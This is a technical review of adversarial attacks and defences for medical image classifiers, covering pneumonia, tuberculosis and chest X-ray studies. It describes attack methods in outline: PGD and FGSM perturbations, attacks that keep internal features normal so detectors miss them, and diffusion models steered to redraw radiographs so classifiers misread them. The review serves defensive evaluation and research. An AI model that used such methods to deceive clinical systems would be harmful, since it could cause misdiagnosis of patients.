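Mouton and colleagues measured how much a network can learn from the faint patterns that adversarial training suppresses. One of their five datasets of small medical images, PneumoniaMNIST, contains chest radiographs of children with and without pneumonia. On unaltered radiographs, a network trained to use only those patterns did almost as well as an adversarially trained one.

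### Robust and non-robust features

The idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all images. With y = +1 for pneumonia and y = −1 for normal lungs, two averages describe it:

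usefulness = average of y · f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of ( the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε )

A feature is useful if the first average is positive. A useful feature is robust if the second average is also positive, and non-robust if it is negative.

Suppose average lung brightness has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, and is 10 levels above the overall mean in children with pneumonia and 10 below it in healthy children. Its usefulness is 10/20 = 0.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by 4 levels can shift the average by 4, or 0.2 standard deviations. That leaves a usefulness of 0.3, so lung brightness is a robust feature.

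A fine stripe pattern can be measured by how much brighter the odd columns of pixels are than the even ones. Neighbouring columns are similar, so the standard deviation of this difference might be only one grey level. If the difference is half a level above the mean in sick children and half a level below it in healthy ones, its usefulness is also 0.5. But an attacker can darken the odd columns by 4 levels and brighten the even ones by 4, which shifts the difference by 8 standard deviations and reduces its usefulness to −7.5.

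Brightness and stripes predict the label equally well, so ordinary training does not reward a network for using one over the other. Adversarial training penalises a network that relies on the stripes.

### Training on non-robust features alone

To find out whether such patterns exist in medical images, Mouton and colleagues borrowed a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues:

1. They trained a network on the original images and kept the training images that it classified correctly.
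2. For each of these images, they picked a target class at random. They then used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to make the network assign the image to that class.
3. They replaced the image's label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on the altered images and new labels, then tested it on untouched images with their original labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary radiographs with many wrong labels. A radiograph with an obvious white patch in the lung might be labeled "normal". The new network can't learn to associate such patches with pneumonia, because they no longer go with that label. If it still does better than chance on untouched images, it must have learned from the tiny changes the attack made, and similar patterns must naturally distinguish the radiographs of sick children from those of healthy ones.

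When Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of unmodified photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they relabelled every image of a given class as the same wrong class. Relying on the robust features would then give the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

The stricter version matters because random relabelling can leak robust features, an effect Goh (2019) measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. In the example above, the attack can push lung brightness by up to 0.2 standard deviations towards the new label. Random relabelling alone would make brightness useless for predicting the label, but this small push makes it slightly useful again, so a network could learn that brighter lungs mean pneumonia. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10 using only provably robust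 features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random relabelling and 6.81%, worse than guessing, with the stricter version. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report that figure for a set of ImageNet photographs. Their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, which makes the leak look larger.

For pneumonia, the size of the leak depends on whether the random draw could return an image's own class, which Mouton and colleagues don't specify. If it couldn't, every pneumonia image was relabeled "normal" and every normal image "pneumonia", as in the stricter version. If it could, about half the images kept their correct label, and robust features may have contributed to the result. A draw that could return the original class fits their statement that the robust features no longer correlate with the new labels.

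### What the pneumonia models scored

*MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) divides PneumoniaMNIST's 5,856 radiographs into 4,708 for training, 524 for validation and 624 for testing. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which for pneumonia is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 50%.

The network trained only on non-robust features was 81.62% accurate on unaltered radiographs, and the network adversarially trained with TRADES was 83.68% accurate. With 624 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the two networks may be equally accurate.

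The standard network's score on clean radiographs appears only as a bar in a chart, without a number. According to Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean scores by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, so the standard network must have scored between about 86% and 96% on clean radiographs. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, both the standard network and the one trained on non-robust features scored 0% on radiographs. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained networks.

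| Images | Classes | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's chest X-rays | 2 | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| Bowel tissue slides | 9 | 76.08 | 57.45 |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 72.60 | 59.00 |
| Abdominal CT | 11 | 73.71 | 67.88 |
| Breast ultrasound | 2 | 74.75 | 64.79 |

Out of 100 sick and 100 healthy children, the adversarially trained model would misclassify about 33 without an attack and 52 with one. The standard model would misclassify 4 to 24 fewer children without an attack, but all 200 with one.

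Whether adversarial training reduces mistakes overall therefore depends on how often attackers alter images. If it lowers clean accuracy by 2 points, the adversarially trained model makes fewer mistakes once attackers alter more than about 3% of images. If it lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, the threshold is about 14%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that every attacker knows the model's weights.

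The result also doesn't show that the non-robust features come from pneumonia. The original radiographs were between 384 and 2,916 pixels wide, and were cropped and shrunk to one size for PneumoniaMNIST. Shrinking leaves a slightly different fine texture in large images than in small ones. If sick and healthy children's images tended to differ in size, that texture would predict the label in this dataset but be useless in another hospital. This is only a guess, but a test on radiographs from a different source could check it.

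### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some tasks force a choice between robustness and accuracy. In a medical version of their example, each patient has one strong sign and d weak ones. The strong sign matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients. Each weak sign is a number with a mean of +η in sick patients and −η in healthy ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

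Averaging the weak signs reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so classifying by the average gives the right diagnosis in more than 99% of patients. But an attacker who can shift every weak sign by 2η can move that center from +η to −η, and the same classifier is then right in fewer than 1% of patients.

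No classifier can avoid this problem in their model. If δ is the share of clean cases it gets wrong, then:

robust accuracy ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) · δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong sign has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 arises because some attacked patients look exactly like unattacked ones. If an attacker reverses the weak signs of a sick patient whose strong sign is correct, the result matches an unattacked healthy patient whose strong sign is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The strong sign is correct in 95% of sick patients and wrong in 5% of healthy ones, so each point of clean accuracy the classifier gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

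More data would not help in this model, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task itself. Other tasks have no such conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe one where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and adversarial training finds it, while ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a pneumonia classifier has to lose accuracy to become robust. Han and colleagues reported that the loss shrinks with more data and dual batch normalisation, and PneumoniaMNIST's training set is about a fortieth the size of theirs.

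The loss of accuracy on clean images is well documented for ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture. The robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. The standard models used older training recipes, so a comparison with standard models trained using newer recipes would probably show a larger loss.

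### Corrupted images

An image can also change by accident, through noise, blur or a different exposure. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on MedMNIST-C, a set of deliberately degraded test images (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024). For PneumoniaMNIST, the changes are blur, JPEG compression, pixelation, four kinds of noise, and shifts in brightness, contrast and gamma (which brightens or darkens mid-greys most), each at five strengths.

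The adversarially trained network performed best on degraded images in four of the five datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 45.78% on tissue slides and 60.90% on retinal scans, compared with 24.89% and 27.72% for the standard networks. It did not perform best on chest radiographs, where even the network trained on non-robust features did well.

Mouton and colleagues don't explain the exception. The list of corruptions can't be the whole reason, because MedMNIST-C uses the same list for the abdominal CT images, where adversarial training did help. The following explanations are conjecture:

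- The faint patterns in the radiographs may survive accidental damage, since random noise disturbs them far less than a calculated change does.
- Adversarial training may have made the pneumonia model depend on brightness. Pneumonia shows up as a whiter area of lung, and a change in exposure can shift brightness by far more than 4 grey levels. A network that recognises organs by their shape would suffer less.
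- Robust features may have leaked into the relabelled training set. This could explain why the network trained on that set did well, but not why the one with adversarial training failed to come first.
- The difference may be due to chance, given the small test set.

Separate scores for each type of corruption would help decide between the first two explanations. If brightness is the problem, the adversarially trained model should do worst on images with altered brightness, contrast or gamma, and hold up well on noisy images.

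Developers who mainly worry about degraded images can also train on them directly, which Mouton and colleagues did not try. When Di Salvo and colleagues did so with PneumoniaMNIST, the AUC on degraded images rose from 84.7% to 92.6%, even though they tested each network on types of corruption absent from its training data.

### Why 4/255 may mean more on a full-size radiograph

Mouton and colleagues used only 32 × 32-pixel images and a single network design, a 16-layer WideResNet. If the original radiograph is 1,000 pixels across, each pixel in the small version covers about 31 × 31 original pixels. A large white patch remains visible at that size, but fine lines and small nodules mostly disappear. They expect similar trends at higher resolution and with other designs, but have not tested either. They also note that the corruptions were artificial, so the results may not apply to images from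 another hospital.

At higher resolution, the same budget allows the attacker a wider range of changes. A 224 × 224 image has 49 pixels for every one in a 32 × 32 image. An attacker can change all 49 identically, which has the same effect as changing the one larger pixel, or change each separately to alter details that the smaller image does not contain.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how image size affects the budget an attacker needs. Reversing the weak signs takes a budget of 2η, or 6/√d. If each pixel is one weak sign, that is 0.19 standard deviations at 32 × 32 and 0.027 at 224 × 224, a seventh as much. The real difference is probably smaller, because neighbouring pixels in a radiograph resemble each other. Still, the estimate is consistent with the results of Ma and colleagues, whose PGD attack reduced full-sized networks to 0% accuracy with a much smaller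 budget of 1/255.

Coarse features don't become more fragile at higher resolution. If no pixel can change by more than 4 grey levels, the average brightness of a lung can't either. A network that used only coarse features could stay as robust on large images as on small ones. But hospitals use high-resolution images because fine detail helps with diagnosis, and faint detail is the easiest for an attacker to overwrite. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 could therefore reduce accuracy more on full-size radiographs than it did here. Developers would need to test several budgets at the resolution they plan to use.

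### Scores on ordinary photographs

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended models for ordinary photographs. It tests them with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The table compares the pneumonia model with RobustBench's leaders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with the ImageNet leader that Bunzel lists.

| Images | Classes | Budget | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
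|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's chest X-rays | 2 | 4/255 | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 |

The pneumonia model has the highest score under attack, but it also has the easiest task, with only two classes. A model that answers "pneumonia" for every child scores 50% under any attack, while a model that gives the same answer for every ImageNet image scores 0.1%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of 32 × 32 photographs, but the leading model's score under attack is 31 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. The pneumonia score also depends on how Mouton and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to two classes, which they don't describe.

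AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. A CIFAR-10 model with an add-on called MeanSparse kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because another attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The ImageNet leader uses the same add-on, so its score may also be slightly too high.

The leaderboard suggests a better pneumonia model is possible. The original 2019 TRADES model scores 53.08% on CIFAR-10, about 21 points below the current leader, whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. According to Bunzel, the newest entries date from 2024, so unlisted models may do better.

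A network with high robust accuracy doesn't necessarily rely on the same features as a person. Mouton and colleagues show a robust network's saliency map concentrated on relevant anatomy, but only for one kidney scan. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers.

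Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time on the images made to fool it or its partner. The average had to be 50% because exactly one network in each pair agrees with whatever a person chooses. Results from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

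## Tuberculosis screening: adversarial training against rejecting suspect images

Adversarial training kept Mouton and colleagues' pneumonia model about 74% accurate under AutoAttack. Lee, Wong and Ebadi (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification*, saw no such benefit in tuberculosis screening. A filter that rejects suspicious images seemed to do far better, with 96.9% accuracy under every attack on their main network, but that figure excludes the rejected images, and they designed none of the attacks to get past the filter.

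### Six networks and two datasets

Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell apart healthy lungs, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They built the larger of their two datasets from public collections:

| Collection | Healthy | Tuberculosis | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 326 | 336 | 0 |
| Montgomery | 80 | 58 | 0 |
| TB Radio | 3,500 | 700 | 0 |
| TB Portals | 0 | 1,049 | 0 |
| TBX11K | 3,800 | 800 | 0 |
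| COVIDx | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |
| Total | 7,706 | 2,943 | 61,440 |

About 85% of these images show COVID-19 and only 4% show tuberculosis. All the COVID-19 images, and no others, come from COVIDx, so a network could score well just by detecting how that collection's images were processed. Lee and colleagues cropped each radiograph to the lungs, which removes most printed text but not differences in sharpness or contrast.

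Some of the counts disagree. The text gives 65,681 COVID-19 images instead of 61,440. The difference, 4,241, equals the number of COVID-19 images in the second dataset, so Lee and colleagues may have added those. They report a test set of 2,024 images, but their chart of right and wrong answers covers more than 3,700, about 57% of them COVID-19.

The second dataset is smaller and less lopsided, with 3,906 healthy, 2,141 tuberculosis and 4,241 COVID-19 images.

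Three of the six networks were convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet v3) and two were vision transformers (ViT Base and DeiT). The sixth, DISTL, is a transformer that learns partly from unlabelled images. One network, trained on a small labelled set, predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and a second network learns from both sets. The other five started from ImageNet weights, and Lee and colleagues froze all but the last three layers before training.

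Accuracy on clean images was 0.962 to 0.988 for the larger dataset and 0.936 to 0.952 for the smaller one. The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD, the Basic Iterative Method and the Momentum Iterative Method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. All four used ε = 0.02, and the last three took 20 steps. On the larger dataset, the attacks cut accuracy to between 0.037 and 0.539, depending on the network and the attack.

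The networks clearly did badly, but some of the numbers are hard to explain. Under white-box attack on the larger dataset, every AUC was between 0.44 and 0.52. An attacker who knows the right answers should push the AUC far below 0.5. Finlayson and colleagues reduced it to 0.000, and Rao and colleagues to 0.027. An AUC near 0.5 could mean that the attack drove every image towards the same answer, or that the software compared attacked images with other patients' labels. In that second case, even a perfect network would have an AUC of about 0.5 and, with the mix of classes in the chart, an accuracy of about 44%. Running the attack code with ε = 0 would reveal this mistake, because accuracy should then match accuracy on clean images.

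The results on the smaller dataset raise more doubts. ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.005 after one step of FGSM, 0.210 after PGD and 0.535 after the Basic Iterative Method. Twenty steps shouldn't do less damage than one. The two iterative attacks should also give similar results because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, they differ only in PGD's random starting point.

The F1 scores are odd too. For four of the six networks, 31 of the 32 F1 scores under attack equal 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy. F1 takes that value when there are no false alarms, which would happen if every test image belonged to the same class or if the software scored each answer only as right or wrong. The exact figures under attack deserve little weight until someone repeats these tests.

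### No gain from adversarial training

Lee and colleagues compared the defences on ResNet-50 with the larger dataset. They used two forms of adversarial training, with PGD examples and with TRADES. The table gives the range over the four white-box attacks.

| Defence | F1 | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393–0.479 | 0.471–0.499 | 0.472–0.539 |
| PGD training | 0.370–0.385 | 0.459–0.505 | 0.389–0.405 |
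| TRADES | 0.399–0.423 | 0.467–0.507 | 0.390–0.422 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.969 |

Neither form of training clearly improved on the undefended network, and both were less accurate than it was under all four attacks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, and to a tendency to overfit to particular kinds of attack. Neither explanation fits the results well. Giving up clean accuracy for robustness should at least make a network more robust, and overfitting to PGD should make it perform better against PGD than against other attacks. The network trained on PGD examples did no better against PGD, where its F1 was 0.374, than against the others.

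Lee and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on clean images, which would help to find the cause. If it was also about 0.4, the training failed, but if it was still above 0.9, the network learned the task without learning to resist the attack. Three features of the setup could have contributed.

Only 30% of the training images were adversarial examples, but this is unlikely to explain a complete lack of benefit. Xie and Yuille's results on ImageNet show that mixing in clean images can weaken adversarial training considerably, but a mixture usually gives some protection. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020), Li, Pan and Zhu trained a ResNet-18 on retinal scans, half of them attacked with FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.005 was 42%, compared with 11.5% after standard training.

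Lee and colleagues froze the early layers of the base networks, but don't say whether they also did so during adversarial training. If they did, the training could not change the filters that pick up faint patterns. For example, if those filters respond mainly to fine stripes, the last three layers can reweight those responses but can't make the filters respond to the brightness of the lung instead.

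The effective size of ε in Lee and colleagues' tests is unclear because they normalised their images. If they used ImageNet's values and applied ε after normalising, 0.02 is only slightly more than one grey level instead of about five. They also don't give the ε they used in training. A mismatch between the training and test values could hide real robustness, because robustness can disappear quickly as ε grows. For example, the best of Li, Pan and Zhu's networks, which also learned from unlabelled scans, was 86.4% accurate at ε = 0.005 and 17.5% at ε = 0.01.

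The paper doesn't establish which of these explanations is correct. To tell them apart, Lee and colleagues would need to retrain with all layers trainable and only attacked images, state the pixel scale, and report clean accuracy for each version. They would first have to rule out a mistake in scoring the attacked images, since that would affect every version. Han and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues got much better results from adversarial training, so the failure here is weak evidence against the method.

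### How the Gaussian filter works

The filter comes from Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, who tested it on ChestX-ray14. It leaves the classifier unchanged and looks at the numbers that reach the classifier's last layer. For a DenseNet-121 there are 1,024 of these features per image. The developer runs the clean training images through the network and calculates the mean of each feature, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new image with features y, the filter computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

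D² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

A large distance means an unusual combination of features. Under a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in 1,024 dimensions), the log-probability of the image falls as D² rises:

ln p(y) = −½ ( D² + ln|Σ| + 1,024 · ln 2π )

The filter rejects the image if this value is below a threshold. Li and Zhu set the threshold so that 95% of the clean training images passed.

The covariance lets the filter detect unusual combinations of features even when each value looks normal on its own. If two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, an image with values of 2 and 2 has a D² of 4.2, which is below the 95% threshold of 6.0 for two features. An image with values of 2 and −2 has a D² of 80, so the filter rejects it, even though neither value is extreme.

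Standard attacks produce such outliers because they keep pushing the features the same way. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, proved this for a network with two classes. Suppose the attacker wants to change the answer from class 0 to class 1. The slope of the loss with respect to feature i is

(1 − p₁) · (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the predicted probability of class 1, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights that connect the feature to the two classes. The weights are fixed and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so the slope never changes sign. If raising a feature helps the attacker at the first step, it still helps at the twentieth, long after the answer has flipped. Yao and colleagues also found that an attack could shift a network's features much further on medical images than on everyday photographs, which makes standard attacks on medical images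 stand out more.

Li and Zhu's results fit this account. They used the same budgets as Lee and colleagues, on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked copies. Against the three iterative attacks, the filter had an F1 of 0.975, about what it would score if it caught every attacked image and wrongly rejected 50 clean ones. Against FGSM, the F1 was 0.936, about what it would score if it wrongly rejected the same 50 clean images and also missed 77 attacked ones. FGSM, the weaker attack, is harder to detect because its single step moves the features less far.

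### Counting the rejected images

With the filter in place, ResNet-50 had the same F1, AUC and accuracy under all four attacks, whether Lee and colleagues computed the attacks on ResNet-50 itself or transferred them from DenseNet-121. They explain that only images that pass the filter count towards the score. The score of 0.969 therefore doesn't cover the rejected patients, and they don't say how many there were.

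The images the filter accepted were probably clean. Without the filter, the network had an accuracy of 0.967 and an AUC of 0.998 on clean images, almost the same as with the filter. Accuracy with the filter was also identical across different attacks, which would be unlikely if many attacked images had got through. Li and Zhu tested their filter on a mixture of clean and attacked images. If Lee and colleagues did the same, they mostly measured how well the network reads unaltered radiographs.

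An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. A hospital's filter receives 1,000 attacked images and rejects 900. The classifier reads 97 of the remaining 100 correctly:

accuracy on accepted images = 97 / 100 = 97%

patients with a correct reading = 97 / 1,000 = 9.7%

The second figure is too harsh if someone else reads the rejected images, because the system gave a wrong answer for only three patients. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a rule that gives credit for rejecting attacks but counts rejecting a clean image as an error. A case is a success only if the system reads the clean image correctly and, for every change within the budget, either rejects the altered image or reads it correctly.

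Suppose that, without an attack, the same system rejects 50 of the 1,000 patients' images and misreads 30. Adding the three misread attacked images gives at most 83 failures, so the system succeeds for at least 91.7% of patients against this attack. The same filter scores 97%, 9.7% or 91.7%. Readers need the rejection rates for clean and attacked images to tell which figure describes a patient's chances.

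Li, Pan and Zhu used a similar rule for their retinal scans, adding up the clean images that the system misread or wrongly rejected and the attacked images it misread. By this count, the benefit of a similar filter varied widely. With a standard network and ε = 0.005, the filter reduced the total only from 965 to 892, out of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. With their best network and ε = 0.01, it reduced the total from 912 to 450.

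Rejecting difficult images also raises the score without improving the classifier. In Li and Zhu's test, the AUC was 0.820 on the mixture of clean and attacked images with the filter, and 0.817 on clean images without it. They suggest that the filter had removed some unusual clean images that were hard to classify.

In tuberculosis screening, those unusual images could come from the patients the programme is looking for. Only 4% of the images in the larger dataset show tuberculosis, and a single Gaussian fitted to all the images mostly describes COVID-19. Li and Zhu's threshold allows the filter to reject 5% of clean training images, so it could reject every tuberculosis case and stay within that limit. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Lee and colleagues would need to report the rejection rate for each class to rule it out.

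MobileNet did not do as well as ResNet-50. On the larger dataset, its accuracy with the filter ranged from 0.994 under FGSM to 0.760 under the Basic Iterative Method, so some attacked images apparently passed the filter. Its accuracy was also exactly 0.760 when the same attack came from DenseNet-121 with a budget two and a half times as large. The filtered ResNet-50 had the same three scores on both datasets (0.969, 0.998 and 0.969), although its clean accuracy was 0.967 on one and 0.949 on the other. Such exact matches are unlikely in separate tests, and Lee and colleagues should check them.

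### When the attacker knows about the filter

Lee and colleagues list the lack of adaptive attacks among their study's limitations. This limitation is serious because detectors tested only on standard attacks have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten proposed detectors in 2017 and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. The properties believed to distinguish these examples turned out not to be inherent to them. Carlini and colleagues later described resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum that gives no evidence of resistance to other attackers.

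Ma and colleagues' detectors were almost perfect against standard attacks on chest X-rays, but Yao and colleagues showed that an attack can get past a range of leading detectors with small changes to the image if it also keeps the network's internal features looking normal. They argue that the sensitivity of medical networks makes careless attacks easier to detect but also gives a careful attacker more room to adjust the features.

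Tramèr found a way to judge a detector's claims before anyone has broken it. He proved that a system which successfully reads or rejects attacked images up to a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that needs no reject option and is equally robust up to ε/2. The conversion works as follows:

1. If the system accepts the attacked image, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search for another image within ε/2 that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

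The search always succeeds on a case that the system handles correctly, because the original clean image is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system's answer for it must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr argues that more computing time by itself is not known to produce much more robust classifiers. If a detector's reported results imply such a classifier, the detector has probably not been tested against a strong enough attack.

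He applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be far more robust than the best then known. One detector for small colour photographs supposedly handled 75% of cases at a given perturbation budget, while the best classifier handled 30% at half that budget. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and other researchers had already broken several of them.

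The same test makes the tuberculosis result look doubtful. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 0.967, so if the filter rejects 5% of clean images and stops every attack at ε = 0.02, the system would succeed on about 92% of cases. That implies a classifier with about 92% accuracy at ε = 0.01, in a study where adversarial training reached about 40% at ε = 0.02. This estimate is rough because the rejection rate is missing, and the low accuracy after adversarial training may be a mistake. But a much simpler explanation than a breakthrough is that an attacker who took the filter into account would get past it.

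### If a radiologist reads the rejected images

A filter can still be useful if a rejected image goes to a radiologist. It would stop an attacker who uses standard tools and doesn't know the filter exists. It might also catch damaged files or images from an unfamiliar scanner, which the classifier may misread. In the invented example, the classifier would misread three of the 1,000 attacked images and the radiologist would read 900.

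The radiologist's workload then becomes the weak point. The filter sends the radiologist 50 of every 1,000 images without an attack and 900 during one. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a screening programme could make images look suspicious without fooling the classifier.

Many tuberculosis programmes would struggle even with the 50. Gasmi, Alanazi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Tuberculosis Detection via Privacy-Preserving, Adaptive-Weighted Deep Models*, note that the disease is a particular problem in regions with few resources, where radiological expertise is limited. False alarms could also be more frequent there. According to *Failure-Aware Robustness Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Tuberculosis Detection*, most tests of tuberculosis models use carefully selected, high-quality images that don't represent the poorer images seen in routine practice. A filter fitted to good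 images may treat a blurred or badly exposed radiograph as an attack. Before relying on such a filter, a clinic would need to measure how many of its own unaltered images the filter rejects, and how many of the rejected images come from patients with tuberculosis.

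## Attacks that redraw the image instead of adding noise

Lee and colleagues tested both of their defences against attacks that change each pixel by a few grey levels. An attacker who can edit an image file can make larger changes, as long as a radiologist would still read the image the same way. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026), Basudha Pal and colleagues used an image generator to redraw radiographs and searched for versions that a classifier would misread. AUC fell from 0.8319 to 0.4878 for a DenseNet that scores 15 findings, and from 0.7561 to 0.5646 for a ResNet that detects atelectasis.

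### How a text prompt changes a radiograph

The generator is Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, guided by a text prompt that describes what the image shows. Pal and colleagues freeze the generator and the classifier, and train only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a placeholder with no meaning of its own. Each round of the attack has five steps:

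1. An encoder compresses the radiograph into a small grid of numbers, z₀.
2. The program mixes in random noise n, which gives z = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · n. A lower α means more noise.
3. The generator looks at the noisy grid and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise as n̂.
4. The program subtracts the predicted noise, and a decoder turns the result back into a radiograph.
5. The classifier scores the new radiograph. Backpropagation then works out how to adjust the text encoder so that the next version gets a more wrong answer.

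Combining steps 2 to 4 shows how the prompt affects the image. The grid that reaches the decoder differs from the original by

√((1 − α) / α) · (n − n̂)

If the generator predicts the noise perfectly, the radiograph comes back unchanged, apart from small compression losses. The attack finds a prompt that makes the prediction slightly wrong in a way that fools the classifier. The noise level limits how much this error changes the image. With α = 0.95, only 23% of the prediction error ends up in the grid, and with α = 0.5 all of it does.

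Pal and colleagues don't give their noise levels, but their method closely follows an earlier attack on breast ultrasound, *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025). That attack used only the 50 least noisy steps of the diffusion process, which mainly affect edges and fine texture. On one set of scans, it fooled a ResNet-34 on 97% of the images that model had classified correctly. Using 20 steps lowered the figure to 83%, and using 100 didn't raise it.

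### A white-box attack without a pixel budget

The attack is white-box because it needs the classifier's weights. To adjust the text encoder, the attacker multiplies two slopes: how the loss changes with each pixel, and how each pixel changes with the encoder's weights. FGSM also uses the first slope.

Pal and colleagues set no limit on how much a pixel may change. Among the altered images that fool the classifier, they keep the one closest to the original, and for the 15-finding task they also penalise visible differences during the search. Neither step guarantees that the image still shows the same disease.

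Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the general definition of such attacks. If o(x) is the label a person would give a realistic image and f(x) is the model's answer, an unrestricted adversarial example is any image with

o(x) ≠ f(x)

Human judgement replaces the perturbation budget, so people must check the images in these experiments. Song and colleagues asked five crowd workers to label each image and took the majority answer. Their definition of an adversarial example also includes ordinary mistakes, since a radiograph that a model misreads without any attack satisfies it. Success rates therefore need to be compared with the model's error rate without an attack here too.

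### Was the new attack really stronger?

The table gives the AUCs that Pal and colleagues report.

| Task | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.7931 | 0.4986 | 0.4531 | 0.4496 | 0.3885 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.7561 | 0.7327 | 0.7451 | 0.6894 | 0.5646 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.6777 | 0.6494 | 0.6625 | 0.5337 | 0.4032 |
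| 15 findings | DenseNet | 0.8319 | 0.5230 | 0.5641 | 0.5373 | 0.4878 |
| 15 findings | ResNet | 0.7810 | 0.5164 | 0.5027 | 0.5380 | 0.4531 |
| 15 findings | EfficientNet | 0.7989 | 0.5232 | 0.4959 | 0.5080 | 0.4441 |

Redrawing gave the lowest AUC in every row, but the pixel attacks in the comparison were surprisingly weak. PGD barely affected the ResNet that detects atelectasis, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack reduced a pneumothorax model's AUC to 0.000. PGD also lowered AUC less than FGSM in three of the six rows, which again suggests a faulty attack. Pal and colleagues don't state the budgets, step sizes or number of steps for FGSM and PGD, so readers can't determine the cause.

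The pixel attacks also left visible noise, which Pal and colleagues contrast with the natural look of their own redrawn images. An attacker can reduce this noise by choosing a smaller budget. Ma and colleagues' PGD attack reduced undefended networks to 0% accuracy at a budget of 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most one grey level. Changes that small keep structural similarity at about 0.98 or higher outside nearly black areas, whereas the redrawn images averaged 0.91. Against an undefended network, well-tuned PGD would therefore probably do more damage than redrawing and be harder to see.

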